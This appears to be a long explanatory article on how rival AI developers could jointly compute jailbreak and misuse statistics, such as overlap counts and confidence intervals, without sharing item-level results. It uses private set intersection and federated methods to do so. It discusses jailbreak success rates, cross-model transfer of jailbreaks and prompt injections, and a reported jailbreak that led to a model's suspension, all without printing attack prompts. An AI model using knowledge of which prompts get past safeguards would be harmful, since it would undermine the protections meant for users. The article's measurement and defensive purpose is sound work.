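# Pooling confidential AI safety test results across developers with vertical federated statistics

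## Safety test results as a table split by column

Vertical federated statistics is a family of methods for computing confidence intervals and hypothesis tests when several organisations hold different facts about the same people or things and will not share their records. "Federated" means that each organisation keeps its own records and shares only intermediate numbers. The methods come mostly from health research, where a hospital may know a patient's diagnoses and a statistics office the same patient's income. AI developers have a similar problem. Each tests its own models for safety failures and keeps the detailed results private, so none of them can tell how much its models' failures overlap with those of its rivals' models.

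### Jailbreak rates and misuse rates

A jailbreak is a technique that gets past a model's safeguards, and the jailbreak rate is the share of attack prompts that get a model to do what it should refuse. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful capabilities, publishes these rates for named models. In November 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* showed a 5.7% chance that a single attempt would get help with chemical weapons from Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, and a 1.4% chance for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In the company's public attack contest that month, rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% to 11.4% across 24 models. MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, instead reports the gap between a model's safety performance under normal conditions and under attack.

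A jailbreak rate also counts all jailbreaks equally, although some unblock one minor behaviour and others a wide range of harmful ones. Two models with the same rate can therefore differ greatly in how dangerous their failures are. To capture these differences in severity, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has proposed a five-level scale, with each level several times more serious than the one below.

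The misuse rate, the share of accounts or requests that a developer has judged abusive, is harder to find in public. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, but calculating a rate would require the total number of accounts. The figure also includes people who broke the terms of service or the rules on supported regions. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans in the same period, so a developer's judgement that an account is abusive can change. The type of abuse also varies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven areas of harm, including cyber operations, fraud and biological misuse.

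### Why developers keep the details private

Outside testers publish jailbreak rates for each model, so the overall rate is not much of a secret. Developers guard the item-level results, which show which prompts jailbroke the model and what it output.

A developer is unlikely to want to give its competitors a list of forty prompts that get past its model's safeguards, because even one such result can lead to a model's suspension. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past the safeguards that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and that Amazon took a jailbreak report to the US government. On June 12 the government imposed export controls. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it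 suspended the model for everyone until July 1. It did so even though Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) classes the jailbreak as minor and reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

Being ranked against competitors is a milder commercial threat, though less comfortable for laboratories than describing their own progress. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research group FAR.AI, says that until recently laboratories described their safeguards in their own terms, usually against their own previous model. Developers also restrict what outsiders may disclose. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that most channels for reporting jailbreaks require overly broad non-disclosure agreements.

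Sharing test logs also carries legal risk. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about recent safety incidents. A prompt-by-prompt log of failures would be natural evidence in such an investigation. A developer could be subpoenaed for its log even if it never shared it with rivals, but each additional copy gives investigators and thieves another place to find it.

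Disclosing the prompts can also do harm. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry department, ISED, advises evaluators to withhold anything about a jailbreak test that could help attackers. It also advises them to keep back a large part of any test set, because published questions end up in the training data of later models, which invalidates the test. Developers who agree to run a common set of prompts have already given up some of this secrecy with each other, but they can still hide which prompts succeeded, which is what an attacker would most want to know.

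### The table

Three hypothetical developers, A, B and C, each run the same 1,000 attack prompts on their own model and record 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. Together, the results form a table with one row per prompt and one column per developer. Each prompt is an item, meaning one thing for which several developers have a result.

| Item | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
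| Prompt 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Prompt 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| … | … | … | … |
| Prompt 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Number of 1s** | **40** | **60** | **50** |

The jailbreak rates are therefore 4% for A, 6% for B and 5% for C, and each developer can compute its own without help. The overlap counts are another matter. An overlap count is the number of items on which two developers both record a 1. Here it is 25 for A and B, 20 for A and C, and 30 for B and C, and 15 prompts break all three models. Together with the column totals, these four numbers fix the whole table except for the order of the rows:

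| Models that the prompt breaks | Prompts |
|---|---|
| None | 910 |
| A only | 10 |
| B only | 20 |
| C only | 15 |
| A and B, not C | 10 |
| A and C, not B | 5 |
| B and C, not A | 15 |
| All three | 15 |

No developer could fill in this second table from its own column alone. Developer A knows that the four rows in which its model breaks add up to 40, but not how the 40 are split among those rows.

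This split is a vertical partition, meaning that the parties hold different variables about the same items. In a horizontal partition, the parties hold the same variables about different items. For example, three testers might each run a different 1,000 prompts on the same model. They could then calculate the overall jailbreak rate just by adding up their breaks and their prompts. In a vertical partition, exchanging totals is not enough to find the overlap, since totals of 40 and 60 are compatible with any overlap from 0 to 40.

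For misuse, the items would be user accounts, or the people behind them, and a 1 would mean that the developer had judged the account abusive. OpenAI has found that malicious actors may use different AI models at different points in their work, so the columns would overlap here too, at least sometimes.

### Intervals, tests and the pooled analysis

Had A drawn a different 1,000 prompts of the same kind, it would probably not have counted exactly 40 breaks. A confidence interval puts a range around the rate to allow for this. For a share *p* of *n* items, the simplest 95% interval is

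*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

which for A comes to 4.0% ± 1.2 percentage points, or 2.8% to 5.2%. B's interval runs from 4.5% to 7.5% and C's from 3.6% to 6.4%. The 95% describes the procedure: over many such test sets, about 95 in 100 intervals built this way would contain the true rate. All of this assumes that the prompts are something like a random sample from a larger stock of attacks. For prompts that experts wrote by hand, that is a generous assumption.

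A hypothesis test starts from a claim, say that A's and B's models are equally easy to break, and calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. If the two sets of results came from unrelated samples of prompts, a gap of 20 breaks or more would occur about 4% of the time, which most researchers would take as moderate evidence against the claim. The test gives this result even though the intervals for A and B overlap. ISED suggests treating overlapping intervals as a warning against declaring one model better, which is reasonable but only a rough guide. However, both models were tested on the same prompts, and a test that accounts for this requires the number of breaks the two share.

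The pooled analysis is the one a statistician would run if all three columns were in one file. It is the benchmark for everything that follows. A method is lossless if its results can be made arbitrarily close to those of the pooled analysis.

Developers can compute the total number of breaks without such a file. A picks a large random number, adds its own 40 breaks and sends the sum to B. B adds 60 and passes the result to C, who adds 50 and returns it to A. A subtracts the random number and announces the total, 150. B and C have each seen one meaningless large number, and A has learned only that the other two had 110 breaks between them.

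This works if every party is honest but curious, meaning that it follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it sees. The assumption usually also rules out collusion. *VAFL* (2026), a recent example from machine learning, assumes that the parties carry out the protocol without colluding but may inspect the messages, random numbers and outputs that reach them. Both conditions matter in the running total. If B adds 30 instead of 60, nobody notices. If A and C compare what A sent to B with what B sent to C, the difference is B's 60. Commercial rivals are clearly curious, but the assumption that they will follow the protocol and not collude needs justification.

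### The methods that exist

The best overview of the field is *Multi-Site Health Research Integrating Complementary Data Sources* (2026), a scoping review, which surveys how much has been published on a topic and of what kind. Domingue, Lévesque and colleagues looked for every published method that gives confidence intervals or hypothesis tests on vertically partitioned data. Their searches of four databases returned 2,887 articles. They removed 324 duplicates, rejected 2,105 articles on title and abstract, and kept 25 after full reading. Five more from the reference lists brought the total to 30, which is few for some 25 years of work. Much of the other writing on vertical partition concerns machine learning, where, as in *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026), the parties train a model together and may then have to cooperate again for each prediction.

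Nine of the 30 articles deal with linear regression, six with logistic regression (for yes-or-no outcomes), three with Cox regression (for the time until an event such as death) and four with other regressions. Another nine cover a mix of methods, including chi-square tests, sign tests, Welch t-tests, structural equation models and causal inference; one article is counted twice. The chi-square and sign tests are the closest fit for the table of prompts because they can compare two columns directly. All four articles on these tests handle only two parties, so A, B and C would have to work in pairs. Domingue and colleagues found no methods for generalised linear mixed models, the standard tool when observations come in correlated groups. Attack prompts often come in groups, as variants of one idea, so this gap would matter for safety tests too.

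The techniques fall into three families. Thirteen articles rely mainly on encryption, in which one party encrypts its numbers, the others do arithmetic on them in that form, and the result goes back to be decrypted. Eleven use secure multiparty computation, which mixes random numbers into the data so that they cancel at the end, as in the running total above. Four use quantities that split into one piece per party, so the pieces only need to be added. Three more articles fit none of these families well, and one mixes encryption with multiparty computation. The standard example of a quantity that splits is the Gram matrix, the table of inner products between every pair of items. For prompts 2 and 1,000 in the table above, A contributes 1 × 0, B contributes 1 × 1 and C contributes 0 × 1, so the entry is 1, meaning that both prompts worked on one model. Overlap counts do not split this way because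 they combine columns held by different parties. The 25 for A and B comes from multiplying A's column by B's, row by row, which neither can do alone because no party holds both columns.

Most of the methods need many rounds of messages. Only six are one-shot, meaning that each party apart from a coordinator sends at most one message and receives at most one. Two further methods for linear regression are one-shot, but only between two parties. The only one-shot method for logistic regression is a special "exact" version, also for two parties. *VALORIS*, a method outside the review's 30, is designed to be both one-shot and lossless for ordinary logistic regression. Eight of the 30 require an outside coordinator, so rival developers would have to find one they all trust.

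It is often unclear how well the results match the pooled analysis. Ten articles compare the two explicitly, but by different standards. One reports agreement to the fifth decimal digit, while another describes its method only as "competitive". A third claims identical coefficients, but the reviewers thought its numbers did not fully support this. Seven articles follow the steps of the pooled computation but never discuss whether they reach the same answer.

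The record on privacy is weaker still. Of the 30 articles, 28 describe their methods with words like "secure" or "private". Ten of them support this with some formal assessment, and only four of those ten consider what a party could learn by combining all the messages. Five articles say only that the parties exchange no raw records, which gives little protection where a party can reconstruct records from the messages. Five articles, including some of the same ones, assume that every party may see at least one variable, often the outcome under study. In a regression to explain why prompts break A's model, the outcome would be A's column, which A wants to hide.

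Domingue and colleagues followed up the works that cite the 30 articles and found few real uses, only two software platforms and one study. The study combined heart rate and sleep data from medical devices with overtime records to examine stress. One platform, D-CLEF, includes a vertical logistic regression. The other, PopMedNet, serves several large US health data networks. Her, Kent, Samizo and colleagues tested vertical regression on it in *Automatable Distributed Regression Analysis of Vertically Partitioned Data Facilitated by PopMedNet* (2021). The reviewers do not say why uptake is so low, but the missing privacy guarantees, the narrow choice of models and the burden of repeated messages keep coming up in their own dealings with data custodians. New methods continue to appear. *High-Dimensional Assisted Learning for Vertically Distributed Data with Blockwise Missingness* (2026) gives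 a procedure for confidence intervals when some parties lack results for whole blocks of items.

These are mostly methods for health data, though six of the 30 articles never mention health, and one, from 2021, sets out a protocol for randomised trials at "industry scale". As of early December 2026, there is no public account of an AI developer using such a method on safety results, so the case for doing so has to rest on the methods themselves. The arithmetic is the same whether a column of 0s and 1s describes prompts or patients. The trust assumptions transfer less well, because AI developers are more likely than hospitals to gain from one another's failures.

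AI developers currently disclose safety information to each other directly. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, exchange information on threats and vulnerabilities under an agreement described in the forum's *Progress Update*. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's public models and shared their findings, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. The closest thing to a private computation is the pilot in *Double Blind Evals* (2026), which ran one organisation's secret prompts on a Google model inside an enclave, a hardware-protected area that keeps its data from the machine's owner. The pilot involved one model and one set of prompts, so there was no second developer's column to compare.

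## Which rates, intervals and tests need more than one developer's data

How much A, B and C have to combine depends on what they want to know. Some quantities need only the totals that outside testers already publish, while others need counts that no single developer has. For the 1,000 shared prompts in the example:

| Quantity | Value | What the developers must combine |
|---|---|---|
| A's own rate | 4.0% | Nothing |
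| Average rate | 5.0% | Total breaks (150) |
| Interval around the average | 3.9% to 6.1% | Total breaks and the sum of the overlap counts (75) |
| B's rate minus A's, with interval | 2.0 points, 0.6 to 3.4 | Both rates and the A–B overlap (25) |
| Prompts that break at least one model | 9.0% | Total breaks, overlap counts and the three-way count (15) |
| Prompts that break all three models | 1.5% | The three-way count (15) |

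The average across models would let the industry track its safeguards over time without naming any developer. The gap between two models ranks them, which the developer of the weaker one may not want. An attacker who can try every model cares about the prompts that break at least one. Prompts that break all three point to a weakness the developers' safeguards share. The similar figure for misuse is the number of distinct people whom at least one developer has judged abusive. Adding up the developers' bans overstates that number if more than one developer has banned the same person.

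### The average rate

A, B and C counted 150 breaks in 3,000 attempts, so the average rate is 5.0%, which they can compute from the running total described earlier alone. The interval is harder to compute because the three rates tend to rise and fall together. If the 1,000 prompts include unusually many strong attacks, all three models break more often, and averaging their rates does not cancel the error.

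The standard error, which is the square root in the simple interval given earlier, measures how far an estimate typically strays from the true value by chance. For *d* developers and *n* shared prompts, the standard error of the average is

√( [ Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ) + 2 Σ (oₖₗ − pₖpₗ) ] / (d²n) ),

where pₖ is developer k's rate and oₖₗ is the share of prompts that break both k's and l's models. The first sum runs over developers and the second over pairs. Each term in the second sum is a covariance, the observed overlap minus the overlap that independent failures would produce. Independent failures would give A and B 0.04 × 0.06 = 0.0024, or 2.4 prompts in 1,000. They actually share 25, so their covariance is 0.0226. The figures for A and C and for B and C are 0.0180 and 0.0270.

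The first sum is 0.1423 and the doubled covariances add 0.1352. Dividing the total by 9 × 1,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.56 percentage points. Treating the columns as independent omits the covariances and gives a standard error of 0.40 points and an interval of 4.2% to 5.8%, which is too narrow. The 3,000 results carry about as much information as 1,540 independent ones.

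Because the average gives each developer equal weight, the part of the formula in square brackets simplifies to Σpₖ − (Σpₖ)² + 2Σoₖₗ. Calculating this requires only the total breaks and the sum of the overlap counts, 75, so the developers can keep their separate rates and overlap counts hidden. An average weighted by usage would require each overlap count separately, as well as usage figures, which developers may also keep confidential. Recruiting more developers also has limited value. If their failures overlapped as much as the current developers' do, the standard error could not fall below about 0.47 points without more prompts, however many developers joined.

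Developers could also skip computing the overlaps and assume the largest possible ones. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses a classical result, the Fréchet bounds, to limit how far two models' errors can overlap. The overlap cannot exceed the smaller of the two rates, so here the counts could be at most 40, 40 and 50. Putting these into the formula gives a standard error of 0.66 points and an interval of 3.7% to 6.3%, barely wider than the correct one. Computing the overlaps privately therefore adds little precision for the average alone, and there is a stronger case for doing it for the other quantities.

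### The gap between two models

When the developers subtract one rate from another, shared luck cancels out. If A's rate is *a*, B's is *b* and the share of prompts that break both is *o*, the standard error of the gap is

√( [ a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) − 2(o − ab) ] / n ).

The covariance now enters with a minus sign. Including it gives the paired standard error of B minus A, 0.70 points, and an interval from 0.6 to 3.4, compared with an unpaired standard error of 0.97 points and an interval from 0.1 to 3.9. The paired interval is narrower because the 25 prompts that break both models provide no information about which is weaker; that information comes from the 35 that break only B's model and the 15 that break only A's.

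In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calls pairing a "free" reduction in variance and recommends it wherever practicable. That describes a tester who holds both columns of results, but rival developers need a joint computation to pair theirs. They can use Miller's sample-size formula to judge beforehand whether the gain justifies the effort. At rates and overlaps like these, detecting a true gap of 2 percentage points 80% of the time takes about 970 prompts with pairing and 1,860 per model without it. The unpaired formula also works when the two models were tested on different random sets of prompts. On shared prompts, its intervals are too wide when failures overlap, which errs on the safe side. Two developers who have only each other's published rates can therefore still compare their models without overstating their precision.

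They might even guess the overlap. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which is 0.49 for A and B. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of a gap is usually close to the variance of one model's score. For models with similar scores, that implies a correlation near 0.5. Plugging 0.5 into the formula that Gorbett and colleagues give for the overlap,

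o = ab + ρ√( a(1 − a) b(1 − b) ),

where ρ is the correlation, yields about 26 shared breaks, close to the true 25. But all of Wang's data come from tests of whether answers are correct, and safeguards may behave differently.

Comparing many developers will also produce some gaps by chance, since even ten developers make 45 pairs. *evalci* (2026), a software library for these calculations, re-analysed a public comparison of several models and corrected for the number of comparisons. After the correction, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

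### Prompts that break any model, or all of them

The number of prompts that break at least one model is 150 − 75 + 15 = 90. The sum of the three models' totals, 150, counts a prompt once for each model it breaks. Subtracting the pairwise overlaps, 75, cancels the count for prompts that break all three models, so the last term adds those 15 back. From the totals alone, the number could be anywhere from 60, if the failures are nested, to 150, if no two models fail on the same prompt. Assuming the failures are independent gives 143, which is more than 50% too high.

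The pairwise overlap counts narrow the range a great deal, but they still allow a three-way count anywhere from 5 to 20, and so a total of 80 to 95 prompts that break at least one model. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often three or more models all fail together. In Chen's tests of 67 models on mathematics problems, every model failed on 5.2% of the problems, whereas a statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% rests on only 17 problems, so the size of the discrepancy is uncertain. Still, developers who want to know about weaknesses common to all their models should directly count the prompts that break every model.

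*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposes dividing the observed rate of universal failure by the rate expected if failures were independent. In the example, universal failure occurs on 15 prompts, compared with an expected 0.12, a ratio of 125. At low failure rates, the expected number is so small that almost any overlap produces an alarmingly large ratio. The count with an interval is easier to interpret.

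### How much real failures overlap

The example assumes a good deal of overlap. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides data to check this directly, from about 6,000 prompts given to seven open-weight models in the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Each model responded harmfully to between 1.5% and 6.2% of the prompts. In total, 509 prompts drew a harmful response from at least one model, 159 from exactly one, and 18 from all seven. If the models had failed independently at those rates, about 1,370 prompts would have drawn a harmful response from at least one model, and practically none from all seven.

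Part of this overlap arises because about half the prompts were harmless. But even if every failure came from the malicious half, we would expect roughly 1,250 prompts with at least one failure if the models failed independently, far more than the 509 observed. The counts also imply that the standard error of the seven-model average is at least 1.9 times what it would be if the models' results were independent. Some of the overlap, though, is between closely related models. On 43 prompts, all three Gemma models failed and no other model did. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) likewise finds, across 20 downloadable models, that jailbreaks transfer reliably between very similar ones.

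Evidence on rival developers' leading models is thinner. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) tested prompt injections, which are instructions planted in content that an AI agent reads. Injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on the other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with only 39.1% for those that worked on DeepSeek-R1. The injections that worked on the strongest model were roughly a subset of those that worked on weaker ones, so the overlap was near its maximum. In the example, 25 of A's 40 breaks (63%) carry over to B, which may understate the overlap.

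*CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, covered seven models from rival developers, with failure rates from 2.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 58.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Only three prompts made all seven fail, but this is weak evidence that the models fail on different prompts, because Claude Fable 5 failed so rarely that few prompts could have made them all fail. Outsiders can count these overlaps without private data by running the same prompts on several public models. A joint computation is therefore worth the trouble mainly for results that outsiders cannot produce, such as tests of unreleased models or judgements about user accounts.

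Overlap counts also go out of date. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, compared 150 small models prompt by prompt. Jailbreak success rates correlated at 0.98 between two copies of the same pretraining run (the long first stage of training), at 0.81 between separate runs on the same data, and at 0.78 between runs on different data. All the models had the same design and safety training, and the figures exclude noise from sampling answers, so rivals' 0/1 columns would probably correlate less. The attack template that worked best on one model was also the best on the other in only 27% of pairs from separate pretraining runs. A developer that pretrains a new model should therefore expect to recompute its overlaps.

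### Prompts made from the same template

The calculations so far treat the 1,000 prompts as independent draws, but attack prompts often come in families, with one template filled in many ways or one request reworded. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tested sets of five paraphrases of requests that could serve either good or bad ends. All five answers were unsafe in 21% of the sets, some but not all were unsafe in another 25%, and none were unsafe in 53%. If the paraphrases had failed independently, at a single rate that left the same 53% of sets entirely safe, almost no set would have had five unsafe answers.

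The remedy is to treat the family as the unit. If family *f* has m prompts, of which b break the model, and the overall rate is *p*, the clustered standard error is

(1/n) √( Σ (b − mp)² ),

with the sum running over families. On three tests of reading and mathematics, Miller found clustered standard errors between 1.1 and 3.05 times the ordinary ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a shortcut for planning, which multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is now the correlation within a family. With families of ten and a correlation of only 0.1, the variance nearly doubles, and A's interval widens from 2.8%–5.2% to 2.3%–5.7%.

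Families also change what the developers have to combine. For the average across developers, *b* becomes the family's total breaks across all models, so the cross terms are products of family counts. A family with three breaks for A and two for B adds 3 × 2 = 6 to the A–B term, even if the breaks fall on different variants. Counting overlaps prompt by prompt leaves out pairs of breaks on different variants, so the developers have to agree on the families before they compute anything.

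Some test sets are clustered in two ways at once. Chang and colleagues used 1,212 prompts that combined 300 harmful requests with 91 templates, so two prompts could share a request or a template. Generalised linear mixed models can account for both kinds of clustering. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, shows how these models can separate sources of variation and estimate how difficult each item is. Domingue and colleagues found no vertical method for this type of model, so a private analysis would have to use a cruder approach.

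Repeated attempts at one prompt also form a family. Kaur cites Anthropic's Claude 2, which produced a flagged response on 4 of 328 held-out prompts, with five responses sampled for each. This gives 328 trials of whether a prompt works at least once in five attempts. The 1,640 responses are not independent trials. A developer could instead record the share of successful attempts for each prompt. This reduces the noise in its own column, but the covariances with other developers' columns remain because some prompts are stronger than others.

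### Rare failures

The simple interval is unreliable when failures are few. If there are none, its width is zero, which implies that the model can never fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of small tests and found that with 100 questions, simple 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Low rates can cause the same problem in larger tests. If a model's true rate is 0.3%, a test with 1,000 prompts will record no failures about 5% of the time, and the simple interval will then miss the true rate.

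The Wilson interval avoids this by including every true rate that would make the observed count unsurprising. With *z* = 1.96, it is

[ p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n).

The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, applies the same idea but uses the exact probability of each count instead of an approximation. It guarantees at least 95% coverage but tends to be wider than necessary, so Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one.

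| Breaks in 1,000 | Simple | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.38% | 0% to 0.37% |
| 2 | −0.08% to 0.48% | 0.05% to 0.73% | 0.02% to 0.72% |
| 15 | 0.75% to 2.25% | 0.91% to 2.46% | 0.84% to 2.46% |

The last row applies to the prompts that break all three models. A developer with no failures needs an upper limit on its failure rate, and the one-sided 95% bound is roughly 3/*n*, the "rule of three". With no failures in 1,000 prompts, the bound is about 0.30%. This result is weaker evidence than it may sound, because a model with a true rate of 0.1% would have no failures in 1,000 prompts 37% of the time.

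Suppose now that A, B and C all report no breaks on the same 1,000 prompts. This gives an upper bound of 0.30% on the share of prompts that break at least one model. The average break rate cannot exceed that share, and the two are equal if the models always fail together, so the safe bound on the average is also 0.30%. Counting the results as 3,000 trials would lower the bound to 0.10%. That would be justified if failures hardly ever coincided, but results with no failures provide no evidence of how often they coincide.

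Families of related prompts weaken the claim further, because clustering makes a result with no failures more likely at any given failure rate. Kaur warns against replacing the number of prompts with a smaller "effective" number when calculating the exact interval, which is meant for a whole number of independent trials. Kaur recommends reporting the exact interval for the actual counts alongside an interval from a model that allows for clustering, such as the beta-binomial.

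### When to use different prompts instead

If the developers want only the average, they can avoid overlaps by each drawing their own 1,000 prompts at random from a common stock and then adding up their breaks. The columns are then independent, so the standard error of 0.40 points is correct, and three clean results do put the average below 0.10%. The developers don't need to line up rows or compute anything beyond the running total.

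Whether separate prompt sets are efficient depends on whether prompts or attempts are scarcer. Matching their precision with shared prompts would take about 1,950 prompts, each run on all three models, so separate sets need fewer attempts but more distinct prompts (3,000). If only 1,000 good prompts are available, splitting them among the three models gives a standard error of 0.69 points, compared with 0.56 for running all of them on every model.

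With separate prompt sets, the comparison of A and B still has the wider, unpaired interval, and the results don't show which prompts break several models. Separate sets also work only if they are drawn at random and each family of prompts stays in one set. If each developer wrote its own prompts, differences between the prompts would look like differences between the models. If variants of one template went to all three developers, their results would covary again, with no shared rows to measure the covariances.

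## Matching the items and measuring them the same way

An overlap count is meaningful only if each row stands for the same prompt in every column and a 1 in that row always records the same kind of failure. Secure computation cannot check either condition, so the developers have to agree on the prompts and the definition of failure beforehand.

### Lining up prompts

Matching test prompts is easy. The developers agree on one numbered list and keep their results in that order. To confirm that they all have the same version, they can compare hashes of the file, which are short codes computed from its contents that change if even one character does. If a developer skips a prompt, they keep its row and mark the result as missing.

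Matching mistakes are easy to overlook. If B's column slips down by one row, B still has 60 breaks and A still has 40, so both rates look right, but each row now pairs results for two different prompts. If the list is in random order, the overlap falls from 25 to about 2, and the developers would wrongly conclude that their models share almost no weaknesses. To catch this, the developers can scatter ten dummy rows through the list and all enter a 1 in them. If the joint count does not include those ten, the columns are misaligned.

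### Matching accounts

For misuse there is no common list. Each developer has its own account numbers, so a match has to rest on something the user gave to both developers, such as an email address, a phone number or a payment card. Ion, Kreuter and colleagues, in *On Deploying Secure Computing*, describe a system Google built to measure advertising, but they assume that the parties already have a common identifier. AI developers could not assume this. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning*, describe the usual first step, in which the parties agree on one identifier and a fixed rule for writing it. Without such a rule, "Ana@Example.com" and "ana@example.com" count as two people.

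The developers also have to agree on what they are counting. Anthropic's threat reports describe operations, and one operation can use many accounts. If A bans fifty accounts from a fraud ring and B bans three others from the same ring, matching by account may find no overlap, even though investigators would count the ring as one shared offender.

Exchanging hashed identifiers would not be safe, because a rival could hash every plausible identifier and look for matches. For example, there are only ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, so a rival could hash them all and recover every number on a hashed list. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023), which proposes publishing the answers to sensitive test questions in hashed form, warns that the same attack works on answers.

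Private set intersection gets around this. It lets two parties find out how many identifiers they have in common without showing each other the rest. In the version that Ion and colleagues describe, A and B each pick a secret number, *a* and *b*, and then:

1. A converts each identifier into a number *h* with a public hash function, raises it to the power *a*, and sends the results to B in shuffled order.
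2. B raises each of these to the power *b*, shuffles them again and sends them back.
3. B hashes its own identifiers, raises them to the power *b*, and sends them to A in shuffled order.
4. A raises B's values to the power *a* and counts how many also appear in the list that came back in step 2.

This works because the order of the exponents doesn't matter, so an identifier on both lists always ends up as *h* to the power *ab*. As a small example, suppose *h* is 3, *a* is 5 and *b* is 7, and we keep only remainders after division by 23. A sends 13, which B raises to the power 7 to get 9. B sends 2, which A raises to the power 5 to get 9 as well. Real systems use numbers far too large to search, and the secrecy of the lists depends on the assumption that nobody can work backwards from them.

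The shuffling in step 2 hides which identifiers matched. OpenMined's *Private set intersection with Diffie-Hellman* describes a simpler version in which one party learns the matching items. Here, that would tell A which of its banned users B had also banned.

B can also attach an encrypted number to each of its identifiers. A adds up the numbers for the matches without being able to read them, and B decrypts the total. In the example in Google's *Private Join and Compute*, an open-source version of the protocol, the two lists share two names, with values of 10 and 30, so the output is two matches and a sum of 40. In *Privacy-Preserving Model Auditing*, a demonstration by the US government team xD, the team used the software to measure how well a model works for different groups when the model's owner isn't allowed to see the personal data.

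For misuse, the attached numbers let developers count shared customers and shared bans at the same time. Suppose A has banned 40 people, B has banned 60, and 25 are on both lists. If each developer enters only its banned accounts, there will be 25 matches, but the other 15 people A banned may be in good standing with B or may never have used its models. B can instead enter all its accounts, attaching a 1 to those it has banned and a 0 to the rest. The number of matches then shows how many of A's 40 have accounts with B, and the sum of the attached numbers shows how many of those B has banned.

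Matching is affordable. Ion and colleagues put one run with 100,000 identifiers on each side at about 8 megabytes of traffic and less than a tenth of a cent. The cost grows in proportion to the length of the lists, so matching two lists of 11.4 million entries each, the number of bans Anthropic reported for half a year, would cost about ten cents.

### What the size of the match reveals

Both parties learn how many identifiers they have in common. Many schemes also reveal the length of each party's list, as Raguso et al. (2026) point out, and a developer that does not publish its number of bans may object to that.

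One count reveals little about any individual unless the lists are very short. Repeated counts are riskier, because a party can alter its list between runs and see how the count changes. Guo, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tried two such attacks in three realistic settings and identified, on average, between 2.0 and 72.7 members of the other party's list. In a contact-tracing example, 135 runs exposed about 26 tokens belonging to infected patients.

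Developers can limit the number of runs. *AnonPSI* (2023) gives the example of a company that allows 15 queries a day, though one run per quarter would be enough for an occasional safety statistic. Developers can also add dummy entries that match by design, as in *The Privacy-preserving Padding Problem* (2021). The dummies add a random amount to the count, so each run reveals less, but the overlap is less precise.

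Matching on several identifiers at once finds more people but also reveals more to the parties. According to *PrivacyGo* (2025), the only publicly available tool for this lets them learn the size of the match for every subset of the identifiers. With an email address, a phone number and a card, they learn seven counts instead of one.

### Missed matches

If the computation misses a fifth of the true matches, the overlap falls from 25 to 20. The count of people banned by at least one developer rises from 75 to 80, because the five unmatched people are counted twice. Missed matches therefore make misuse look more widespread and less concentrated than it is.

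With three developers, matching errors accumulate. Suppose the ban lists overlap as the prompts do in the example, and matches fail because each developer lacks a usable identifier for about one person in ten. The count of people banned by all three then falls from 15 to about 11, and the count banned by at least one rises from 90 to about 100.

If the developers knew what share of matches they were missing, they could correct for it. For example, if they found 20 matches and knew they were missing 20%, they would divide 20 by 0.8 to get 25. They could estimate the missing share using volunteers who have accounts with both developers. But someone who expects to be banned is more likely than a volunteer to use a new email address and a new card with each developer, so the share missed among abusers is probably higher than the estimate, and the corrected overlap would still be too low.

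False matches have the opposite effect. They can occur when a phone company reassigns a number or several people in an office pay with one card. In ordinary record matching, clerks review doubtful pairs. Here nobody sees the pairs, so the developers have to set the matching rule in advance and accept its errors.

### What counts as a break

For prompts, the harder problem is deciding which answers to record as a 1. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, could not reproduce some published attack success rates, partly because there is no standard definition of success. Some studies count any answer that does not explicitly refuse as a success, others require a substantive attempt, and others require an answer that fulfils the harmful purpose of the request.

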